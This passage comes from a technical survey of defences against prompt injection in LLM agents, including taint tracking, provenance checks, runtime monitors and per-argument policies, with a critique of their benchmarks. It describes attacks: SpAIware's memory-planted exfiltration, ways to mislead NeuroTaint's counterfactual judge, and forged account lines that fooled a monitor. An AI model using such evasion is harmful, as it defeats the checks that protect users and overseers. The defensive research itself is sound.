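The proof covers only small changes to the embeddings of one particular prompt. An attacker would instead write a different email, and the theorem, unlike noninterference, does not bound the effect of that change.

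The formula can also give a low score to an input that decided the call. Suppose the next token will be either "pay" or "skip". The entries of *F* then have size *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of "pay". This size is 0.25 at even odds. If an email has raised *p* to 0.999, the size is about 0.001, so for small τ the score is about 250 times lower, other things being equal. A small change to the email then has little effect on *p*, even if the email is the only reason for the payment.

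Štorek and colleagues report near-perfect recall on three benchmarks, including AgentDojo. A high score alone does not show a violation, so they pass the flagged flows to a language model for review. With GIF, the small model Qwen 3 8B matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 alone, at less than one eightieth of the inference cost.

GIF needs access to a model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. Štorek and colleagues found that flows measured in a small open model often carry over to a different model up to 200 times larger. This makes the method more practical, but the proof applies only to the model that supplied *J*. The evidence for the larger model is only experimental.

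### Removing a source and asking again

A more intuitive test of influence is to remove an input and see whether the agent still makes the call. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in NeuroTaint, a tool that examines the records of an agent's run. Because it works only after the run has finished, it can help someone investigate or reverse a payment but cannot stop one.

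NeuroTaint first checks whether text from an untrusted source reappears in the arguments of a consequential call. It looks for a unique code it attached to the source, for matching sequences of characters, and for similar meaning in the whole text or in parts of it. If it finds nothing, it runs a *counterfactual* test, which replaces the source with a neutral placeholder such as "No relevant information found" and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

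This can catch cases like the landlord payment, where every argument is clean. But the published prompt instructs a language model to predict what the agent would do, and the agent is not run again. The confidence NeuroTaint reports is also the judge's estimate, and nobody has calibrated it.

Even with perfect prediction, comparing one pair of runs could reveal influence but not rule it out, as with noninterference. In the plumber example, suppose the tenant's email is about parking. Replacing it with a placeholder changes nothing, so the test finds no influence. But a complaint in the same email would have stopped the payment, so the tenant did have influence over whether it was made.

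NeuroTaint also removes sources one at a time. If a call requires two sources, removing either one prevents it, and the tool reports both. But if two emails contain the same instruction and either is enough to cause the call, removing just one doesn't prevent it, so the tool reports neither.

### The comparison with FIDES

Cai and colleagues built their own benchmark, TaintBench, because they knew of no other that labeled flows from sources to sinks. It has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content should reach or influence a sink. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini and took the majority verdict. NeuroTaint's F1 score was 0.928, against 0.522 for a baseline they call FIDES.

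The baseline had a lower F1 score than a detector that raised an alarm in every scenario. Such a detector would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 score of 0.667.

The FIDES baseline also behaves unlike the system Costa and colleagues describe. Once their basic planner has read a poisoned page, it labels every later call untrusted, so it should raise far too many alarms but miss very few flows. The baseline missed 92 of the 200. In one example, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to submit the agent's findings to an outside address, and the agent follows it. Cai and colleagues record this as a miss for FIDES, but the published planner would label the call untrusted, and the trusted action policy would block it.

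Cai and colleagues describe the baseline as relying mainly on labelled sources and sinks and on known paths between tools. Their description includes nothing that corresponds to a context label, and they do not report running Microsoft's code. On four of the 20 frameworks, the baseline raised no alarm in any of the 80 scenarios, which suggests that it did not recognise the sources there. The 0.522 is therefore a score for their reconstruction and is weak evidence about FIDES itself.

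The results by type of scenario also show where NeuroTaint is weak:

| Scenario | Number | NeuroTaint alarms | Baseline alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text copied almost directly | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Source text rewritten or buried in a long document | 60 | 52 | 40 |
| Source affects only the decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow crosses sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Source trusted or unlabelled | 10 | 10 | 1 |
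| No flow, but source and sink share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Other scenarios with no flow | 186 | 2 | 97 |

NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the source and the sink merely shared a topic. Its precision of 0.921 depends on how rare such scenarios are in TaintBench. An office assistant that reads and writes about the same project all day might encounter them much more often.

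The tools had almost equal F1 scores on two benchmarks by other researchers, with 0.994 against 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent and 0.760 for both on part of ToolEmu. Those benchmarks test whether an action was unsafe, not whether a source influenced it.

TaintBench's correct answers come from the design of each scenario, not from what the agent did in a particular run. Stronger models refuse many of the planted instructions, so when NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, many of the flows counted as missed may never have happened.

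The benchmark does support the narrower claim that NeuroTaint can often distinguish runs in which a source influenced a call from runs in which the source and the call merely both appeared. Context labels are not designed to make that distinction. NeuroTaint still missed 13 of the 200 flows, which may be acceptable for an investigation but makes it a poor basis for approving payments.

### Labels across memory and sessions

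Many agents save notes and preferences for later conversations. If the software saves the text without its label, an attacker's words can later appear to be the user's own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. An attacker planted instructions in a document or website, and the app saved them in its long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by adding the text to the address of an invisible image.

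The remedy is to store the label with the text, as Girrens and Wang do in SPA. When a plan retrieves a stored item α into a variable *x*, their checker sets

label(*x*) = label(α) ⊔ pc

The pc label covers any test that decided which item to fetch, such as a confidential diagnosis that selects one of two public leaflets.

NeuroTaint keeps a graph that links each piece of text to the tool call that produced it. When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint stores the note's labels with it. It also saves the graph at the end of each session and reloads it at the start of the next. In one TaintBench scenario, an agent saves a confidential sales forecast on Monday and uses it in a report on Thursday, and the graph links the report to the forecast.

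Cai and colleagues argue that labels are lost between sessions if they are kept only while an agent runs. This explains why their baseline found only five of the 30 flows that cross sessions or agents. The loss is not inherent to information-flow control, since the rules of Costa and colleagues also label stored data. NeuroTaint itself had its highest miss rate with Mem0, a framework for agent memory, where it missed three of ten flows.

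Tools can lose labels too. Zhong and colleagues describe an assistant with one tool that sends messages, including private ones, and another that reads sent messages and labels them public. If the assistant sends a private note to its own user and then reads it back, the note is now labeled public. No screener can correct this, because the label is wrong before it reaches the screener.

Memory also makes the timing of influence estimates important. If the software wrongly decides, while saving a summary, that a web page had no effect on it and drops the page's label, every later session will treat the summary as trusted, and nothing in the store will reveal the mistake. NeuroTaint avoids this by keeping the full list of sources and testing their influence only when the agent makes a consequential call.

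### Text written to mislead the estimator

None of the tests of RTBAS or NeuroTaint described above includes an attacker trying to fool the estimator. AgentDojo's planted instructions target the agent, and Cai and colleagues fixed their scenarios before comparing the tools, whereas real attackers could adapt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that persistent attackers have repeatedly got past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data, and conjectures that they always will.

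An attacker can exploit NeuroTaint's counterfactual test because the judge reads the original conversation, including the attacker's text. For example, an email requesting a transfer could add that the user had already scheduled it last week. If the judge concludes that the agent would have made the transfer anyway, NeuroTaint reports no influence. If this fails, the attacker can send the instruction from two different addresses. NeuroTaint removes only one source at a time, so the other copy stays in the conversation.

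A language model that reviews alarms is exposed in the same way. Cai and colleagues had several models review NeuroTaint's 203 alarms and included the source text in the evidence each one received. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6, dismissed all 16 false alarms but also eight real flows, even though no one had tried to mislead it. GIF's scores do not come from a model's opinion, but an attacker with a copy of a similar model could rewrite an email until its score dropped.

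The same trick has a different result when the software masks text before the model acts. If an attacker convinces the RTBAS judge that an email is irrelevant to the task, and the join comes out as trusted, the software hides the email, so its instructions never reach the planner. The attacker can gain only if the software hides something else along with the email, as the plumber gained when it hid the tenant's complaint.

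## Checking where each tool argument came from

Instead of estimating influence, software can record where each value in a tool call came from and apply a separate rule to each argument. Such a record is the value's *provenance*, and it can cover three different things:

- *value provenance* is the source that supplied the value;
- *selection provenance* is whatever caused the agent to use this value instead of another;
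- *decision provenance* is whatever caused the agent to make the call at all.

### One payment, several labels

Suppose an office manager tells an assistant to pay 480 euros for the invoice that arrived this morning. The invoice came by email from outside the company and names a supplier, Nordhof Printing. The assistant looks up the name in the company's directory, which only the accounts department can edit, and pays the account listed there.

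```
invoice = read_email(latest)
name    = query_llm("Which company sent this invoice?", invoice)
account = directory_lookup(name)
pay(account, 480)
```

| Part of the call | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the account number | the company directory | trusted |
| Selection of the account number | the name on the invoice | untrusted |
| Value and selection of the amount | the manager's request | trusted |
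| Decision to pay | the manager's request | trusted |

The account number is genuine, but the supplier's name on the invoice determined which number was looked up. This is the table-lookup problem from ordinary programs, with the directory as the table and the supplier's name as the index.

The last row assumes that the software hid the invoice from the planner's model. If the model read the invoice before requesting the payment, the decision is untrusted too. Even when the text is hidden, the sender has some influence over the decision, because an invoice that names a company missing from the directory prevents the payment.

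If the directory lists 200 suppliers, the sender can choose among 200 accounts, which is log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits of influence. A stranger cannot send money to their own account this way, but a supplier in the directory can bill for work it never did, and anyone can make the company pay the wrong supplier.

Several plausible rules give different results for this payment:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The account must be in the directory | pay |
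| The account must be trusted, and a lookup result gets the directory's label | pay |
| The account must be trusted, and a lookup result gets the join of the directory's label and the search term's label | refuse |
| The decision must be trusted, and the planner has not read the invoice | pay |
| The decision must be trusted, and the planner has read the invoice | refuse |
| The user must have named the payee | refuse |

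FIDES and SPA both label lookup results by the third rule. In SPA, Girrens and Wang join the labels of a tool's inputs with the label of its output. The policy Costa and colleagues used on AgentDojo ignored argument labels, so it would still have allowed this payment if the planner had not read the invoice.

The last rule matches the danger most closely. It blocks the payment here because the manager mentioned only "the invoice", but it would allow the payment if the manager had asked the assistant to pay Nordhof's invoice. The assistant might still take the name from the email, but the software could compare it with the name in the request. The third rule would block the payment even then, because it depends only on where the search term came from.

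The drawback is that many requests do not name a payee. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe a typical AgentDojo request as one to read a file and pay the bill in it, so the recipient, amount and payment reference all come from the file. They expect real users to specify at least one of these. When a request leaves out the payee, the software can ask the user to confirm the payee or look for an open purchase order with that supplier in the company's records.

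### Trusted values that nobody authorised

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term *trusted-but-unauthorized* for a value that comes from an acceptable source but is not the one the user meant. In its example, a user asks an agent to send a quarterly summary to the user's manager. A provenance check blocks an address taken from a malicious web page but allows a different person's address taken from a trusted source. The paper proposes checking every argument that directs the agent's authority against both a record of what the user asked for and a provenance policy. In its strictest configurations, the software refuses the call if it can't settle either check.

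The hard part is working out what the user asked for. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes filling in the details of a permission from extending it. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the report's file name. If the same result contains an instruction to send a copy to someone else, following it would extend the permission. The paper's system, SARA, uses a separate model to detect tool results that suggest actions, without judging whether they are malicious. After such a result, SARA checks every consequential call against the user's goal and the evidence from earlier authorised calls. An argument that first appeared in a suggested action does not become acceptable just because it reappears later in the agent's history. In the paper's four main test settings, at most 0.63 percent of attacks succeeded.

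Whether the invoice supplies a detail or extends the permission depends on what the manager meant. If the manager meant "pay whichever company the invoice names", the name is a detail that the invoice may supply. If the manager meant "pay what we owe", an invoice for work nobody ordered extends the permission. The request and the invoice have the same wording in both cases.

The decision to pay can also depend on the model's judgement. Had the manager asked the assistant to pay only if the invoice looked reasonable, the model would have had to read it, and the sender could have written it to look reasonable. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that systems which constrain tool calls, such as CaMeL, leave this kind of judgement unprotected. They propose that adding irrelevant content δ to the data *d* should never change the agent's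 decision *J* on a request *q*:

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

Content is irrelevant if it would not change a correct reasoner's answer. The condition therefore covers a boast added to a product review but not a false supplier name on an invoice, since a correct reasoner would also report the name on the invoice.

### Recording origins by matching values

To apply any of these rules, the software has to know where each tool argument came from. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), most agent frameworks copy values as text at every interface, including inputs, the tool arguments the model writes, and tool results. When the model writes an account number into a payment request, nothing attached to the number shows where it came from.

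Systems reconstruct that link in different ways. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such records, separates how a system produces its records from how well it protects them against later changes. The survey found few systems with any reported protection against tampering.

The most literal method is exact matching. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call immediately before it runs. The software first stores a copy of every argument, or a reference to a fixed version of a file, so that the agent cannot change a value after the check. It then compares each stored argument with the values that have appeared so far. If the account number equals one that the directory returned, the software links the payment to that lookup. If nothing matches, it records the argument as a new value.

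The links form a graph, and PACE searches it for paths from untrusted values to unsafe effects. Everything a tool returned counts as untrusted, including an account number from the company's directory, so this check alone would propose blocking the Nordhof payment along with many harmless calls. A second check compares the call's effects with a permission that the software derives only from the user's request. The permission limits the purpose, resources, arguments and budget, and text that the model generates cannot widen it.

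Exact matching cannot trace a value that the model has rewritten. PACE also recognises secrets in a fixed set of other encodings, but it misses paraphrases, translations and values that the agent sends in pieces. Its proof about paths excludes strings the model composed itself. The path search also ignores links that record control or intent. For example, if a manager types two account numbers and an email persuades the model to use the second, the payment's account number matches the manager's request and the graph contains no path from the email to the payment.

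Li and colleagues switched the checks on and off in a set of 1,167 test cases with a Qwen model. The table gives their results for AgentDojo and for PASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents:

| Checks in use | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | PASB attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 41.4% |
| Paths only | 0% | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| Permission only | 0% | 64.6% | 0% |
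| Complete system | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

The permission check provided most of the security with much less overhead. Tracking where values came from added little security in these cases once the software also checked what the user had authorised. The researchers acknowledge that several reduced versions were as secure as the complete system.

On eight full benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. When the researchers searched for attacks adapted to PACE, none of 30 attack goals succeeded, compared with 21 without PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate could still be as high as 11.4 percent. All these results come from a version that can restore a call blocked by the path check if the permission check approves it. The proof about paths does not cover restored calls, so it applies to a different version of PACE from the one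 tested.

### Asking the model for its sources

Agent-Sentry has the model report where each tool argument came from by adding two fields to the argument. In one, the model lists the sources it used, and in the other it labels the value as copied, derived or generated. The software removes both fields before running the tool. These reports can cover paraphrased or translated values, which exact matching would miss.

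Planted instructions may already have taken over the model that reports where each argument came from, so Sequeira and Iqbal do not fully trust its report. The software compares each argument with the text of all earlier untrusted results, which catches cases where the model attributes an account number to the user but copied it from an email. This comparison also fails if the model changed the value.

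Agent-Sentry then makes its decision in up to three steps:

1. A classifier trained on earlier runs allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous, using the origins and the order of the calls but not the meaning of any text.
2. For an ambiguous call, the software checks sensitive arguments against a list of values from earlier harmless runs.
3. If that does not settle the matter, a language model compares the call with the user's request and short excerpts from the sources.

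On the researchers' own benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8 percent of attacks and allowed 96.4 percent of harmless runs. The classifier alone made 96.1 percent of the decisions. On runs from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3 percent of successful attacks and allowed 95.1 percent of harmless runs. These tests replayed recordings, so no attacker could adapt to the defence.

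The classifier's design assumes that every injected call has at least one argument from an untrusted source. That is false for the landlord payment, where the email only triggers the call. It is also false for the Nordhof payment if the model correctly attributes the account number to the directory. If the classifier labels the Nordhof payment as ambiguous, the second step will probably approve it, since the company has paid this supplier before. Under the published formula, that step approves any value on the list, even one that came from an untrusted source this time. The accompanying description, however, also requires a trusted source.

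Sequeira and Iqbal say that the third step will not reliably catch a forged invoice that looks just like a real one. That step checks for commands and claims of authority where the source would normally contain only information, and a good forgery has neither. They also exclude ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices.

### Carrying references instead of text

Software does not have to reconstruct a value's origin if it keeps a record of it throughout. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* describes systems in which the model refers to values in a running program by name. With variable passing in FIDES, for example, the model would write `pay(#account_1, 480)`. Long numbers, unusual formats and translations cause no difficulty, because the model never copies the named value.

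References do not help with values the model has to compose, such as a summary or a search term. They also do not show why the model chose `#account_1` over `#account_2`.

*Agent libOS* (2026) states this limit explicitly. Its software records the chain from a model's request through the tool and any human approval to the resulting effect, and identifies missing links. But the records don't establish whether one text caused the model to act on another, and the software never accepts them as permission to act. For the Nordhof payment, the software would have a complete record of the email, the lookup and the transfer, but it would still need a separate rule about who may choose a payee.

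Matching, self-reports and references are all much better for tracing values than decisions. For decisions, a system has to rely on the context label, keep the text away from the planner, or estimate the text's influence, for example with a counterfactual test.

### Forging the record

All these methods also assume that an attacker cannot write to the record. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by replaying recorded AgentDojo runs through a monitor, a program that checks each tool call against a rule about everything that happened earlier in the run.

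Two runs can make the same calls: read the inbox, get the transaction history and send money. In the first, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, the history lists the supplier's account, and the money goes to that account. In the second, an email contains a planted instruction, and the money goes to an account that appears only in that email. The last call looks equally ordinary in both, so a monitor has to use the earlier steps to tell the runs apart.

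A simple rule flags every transfer without a prior approval. A more precise one flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in account records:

transfer(*p*) and not previously known_payee(*p*)

On runs with GPT-4o, the change had this effect:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
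| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any outgoing message without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown contact | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The 24 percent is six of only 25 harmless banking runs. When Kekatos and colleagues combined 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the precise rule cleared 75 runs that the simple rule had flagged, and flagged none that the simple rule had cleared.

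The precise rule depends on how the monitor decides that a payee is known. The monitor searched the run's text for account numbers laid out as they would be in a record, and an attacker can imitate that layout. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run, naming the attacker's account or address in the expected layout. The monitor then accepted 94.0 percent of the 403 bank transfers and 99.0 percent of the 203 emails it had flagged. Mentioning the same account in an ordinary sentence had no effect. The attack doesn't need to deceive the language model, since the added line only has to pass the monitor's check.

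Accepting only text that arrived as a tool result would not have been enough. An email also reaches the agent as a tool result, and the rule for contacts already had this restriction when 99 percent of its alarms disappeared. The remedy was *call-answer binding*. The monitor now trusts a value only if it appears in the answer to a lookup that the agent itself made:

known(*p*) if and only if the agent issued lookup *t* and the result of *t* contains *p*

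With the repaired rule, none of the planted lines worked, and the monitor flagged exactly as many attacks and harmless runs as before. The original and repaired rules are indistinguishable on recordings without planted lines, so an evaluation without an attacker would not have revealed the original rule's weakness.

The remedy has limits. Kekatos and colleagues tested four ways of writing the planted line, and they note that an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or take over the tool would still succeed. The system also needs a list of which lookups count, because reading the inbox is also a tool call that returns a result. Even a genuine transaction history may include strangers, since anyone who has sent the user money appears in it.

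Binding would not stop the Nordhof payment either, because the agent did issue the lookup and the directory did return that account. The rule establishes more reliably where a value came from, but not who supplied the search term.

Kekatos and colleagues propose further conditions that come closer. A trusted contact should date from before the current session, an approval should name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee should need explicit confirmation. They could not test these conditions because the recordings contain neither times nor approvals. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. The study only replayed recordings, so it also doesn't show what an agent would do after the monitor blocked a call.

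### The case for a rule per argument

Once a system has origins for each argument, it can check them separately instead of treating the call as a single unit. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to determine the body of the email but should not influence the recipient. If the system gives the whole call one label, it cannot distinguish an ordinary summary from a message redirected by an attacker, since both contain untrusted data. It must then either block the summary or allow the attack.

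Girrens and Wang take the strict option in SPA. They compare the join of all the argument labels with a single limit for the tool, so one argument with too little trust is enough to reject the call.

PACT, the system that Fan and colleagues built, gives each argument one of six roles:

| Role | Examples |
|---|---|
| Target | recipient, web address, account, file path |
| Command | shell command, executable query |
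| Credential | password, access key |
| Content | message body, summary, report |
| Selector | a value that picks out an object |
| Control | a setting that changes how the tool behaves |

Each value carries a trust level τ and a set *O* of all the sources that contributed to it. Combined values keep the lowest trust level and all the sources. Before a call, the software checks every argument *v<sub>i</sub>* against the minimum trust and the forbidden sources *F<sub>i</sub>* for its role:

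τ(*v<sub>i</sub>*) ≥ τ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>min</sup> and *O*(*v<sub>i</sub>*) ∩ *F<sub>i</sub>* = ∅

An argument may also have to meet other conditions, such as passing a trusted validation step. The summary is allowed because content may come from any source, but a recipient copied from the page is not.

Fan and colleagues first tested this with correct origins supplied by hand. Agents completed 8.3 percent of the harmless tasks with one all-or-nothing rule per call, 58.3 percent with one trust threshold for all the arguments of a call, and 100 percent with a rule for each role. No attack succeeded under any of these rules. The false refusals in these tests therefore came from coarse rules, not from the use of outside data.

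In the full AgentDojo test, the software had to infer the roles and origins itself. The table shows the share of tasks completed with the three strongest models:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

CaMeL and PACT both stopped every attack on these models. This is weak evidence of security because, judging by the percentages, the undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 attacks. For two weaker models, the share of attacks PACT stopped is 96.3 percent in the paper's text but 100 percent in its table. The gain in completed tasks is better evidence, although the researchers measured it against their own versions of the other systems.

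They also describe FIDES as checking each call as a whole, although it labels arguments separately and so already supports rules for individual arguments if someone writes them.

PACT makes most of its mistakes in writing and applying such rules. On 20 real tools, it assigned the right role to 87.1 percent of arguments and the right origin to 77.4 percent. An argument called `query` may be a harmless search term in one tool and a database command in another.

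### When every argument passes

Fan and colleagues exclude attacks in which the model calls a dangerous tool with trusted constants. The landlord payment is an example. Its account and amount satisfy every rule for their roles, so PACT would allow the payment even if an email had triggered it.

Whether the Nordhof payment passes depends on the specification someone has written for the directory tool, because PACT uses it to label the tool's output. If the specification marks everything from the directory as trusted, the account passes and the invoice's influence disappears from the record. Fan and colleagues report that labelling tool outputs as too trusted is the most important remaining failure in practice. A stricter rule for the lookup's `name` argument would block untrusted search terms, but it would also prevent an agent from looking up a stranger's company just to show the user its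 address.

A better place for the refusal is the payment itself. The lookup can run with any search term, provided that its result also gets the search term's label. The software then checks each argument against its own limit *m<sub>i</sub>*, and checks the call label separately:

ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> ⊑ *m<sub>i</sub>* for every argument *i*, and ℓ<sub>call</sub> ⊑ *m*<sub>call</sub>

For an email, *m<sub>i</sub>* can be untrusted for the body and trusted for the recipient. The Nordhof payment fails the first condition because of its account number. The landlord payment fails the second if the planner has read the email. Using both conditions keeps most of the benefit of separate rules, but only if the software keeps untrusted text away from the planner. Otherwise, the call label is untrusted, so the call fails the second condition and is refused whatever its arguments are. A refusal notice also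 needs a label.

### Which argument needs which check

The right limits depend on what each argument can do:

| Argument | Acceptable source of the value | May untrusted data select it? | Additional check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient or payee | the user or a genuine directory lookup | only if the user confirms | compare with the name in the request |
| Amount | the user or a trusted order | only if the user confirms | a limit per payment and per day |
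| File path | the user or a trusted file listing | for reading, often; for overwriting or deleting, no | stay inside a permitted folder |
| Command | the user or the developer | no | pass untrusted text only as data |
| Message body | any source | yes | every recipient may read the contents |

The amount needs its own rule because it can be wrong even when the payee is correct. None of PACT's six roles obviously fits an amount. If the manager had asked the assistant to pay "whatever the invoice says", Nordhof could have asked for 4,800 euros instead of 480, and even a perfect check on the account number would not have prevented the overpayment. A spending limit reduces the possible loss even if nobody knows where the number came from, but it must apply to the total as well as to each payment, since an attacker can split a large sum into several small invoices.

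The same file path may be safe in one argument and dangerous in another. Qu and colleagues mention a path that the user meant as a file to read but that the agent passes as the place to write. The path's origin is the same in both cases, so the rule has to be set for a particular argument of a particular tool. How the agent selects a path also matters. A trusted listing of the user's documents contains only genuine paths, but a stranger's email should not determine which of them the agent deletes.

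Commands need the strictest treatment, because checking a command's text would not have stopped customers from misusing the support-ticket script. Only trusted data should determine which command is chosen and whether it runs, unless someone has judged every available command to be harmless in any order.

The message body can be untrusted, but the recipients still need permission to read everything that went into it. A trusted recipient may also believe what the body says. Fan and colleagues exclude harmful text in permitted content from PACT's guarantee. A summary of a malicious page, for example, may contain false claims or more planted instructions. If the boss uses an assistant to read email, that assistant's mailbox tool should label the summary as untrusted even though it came from a colleague's account.
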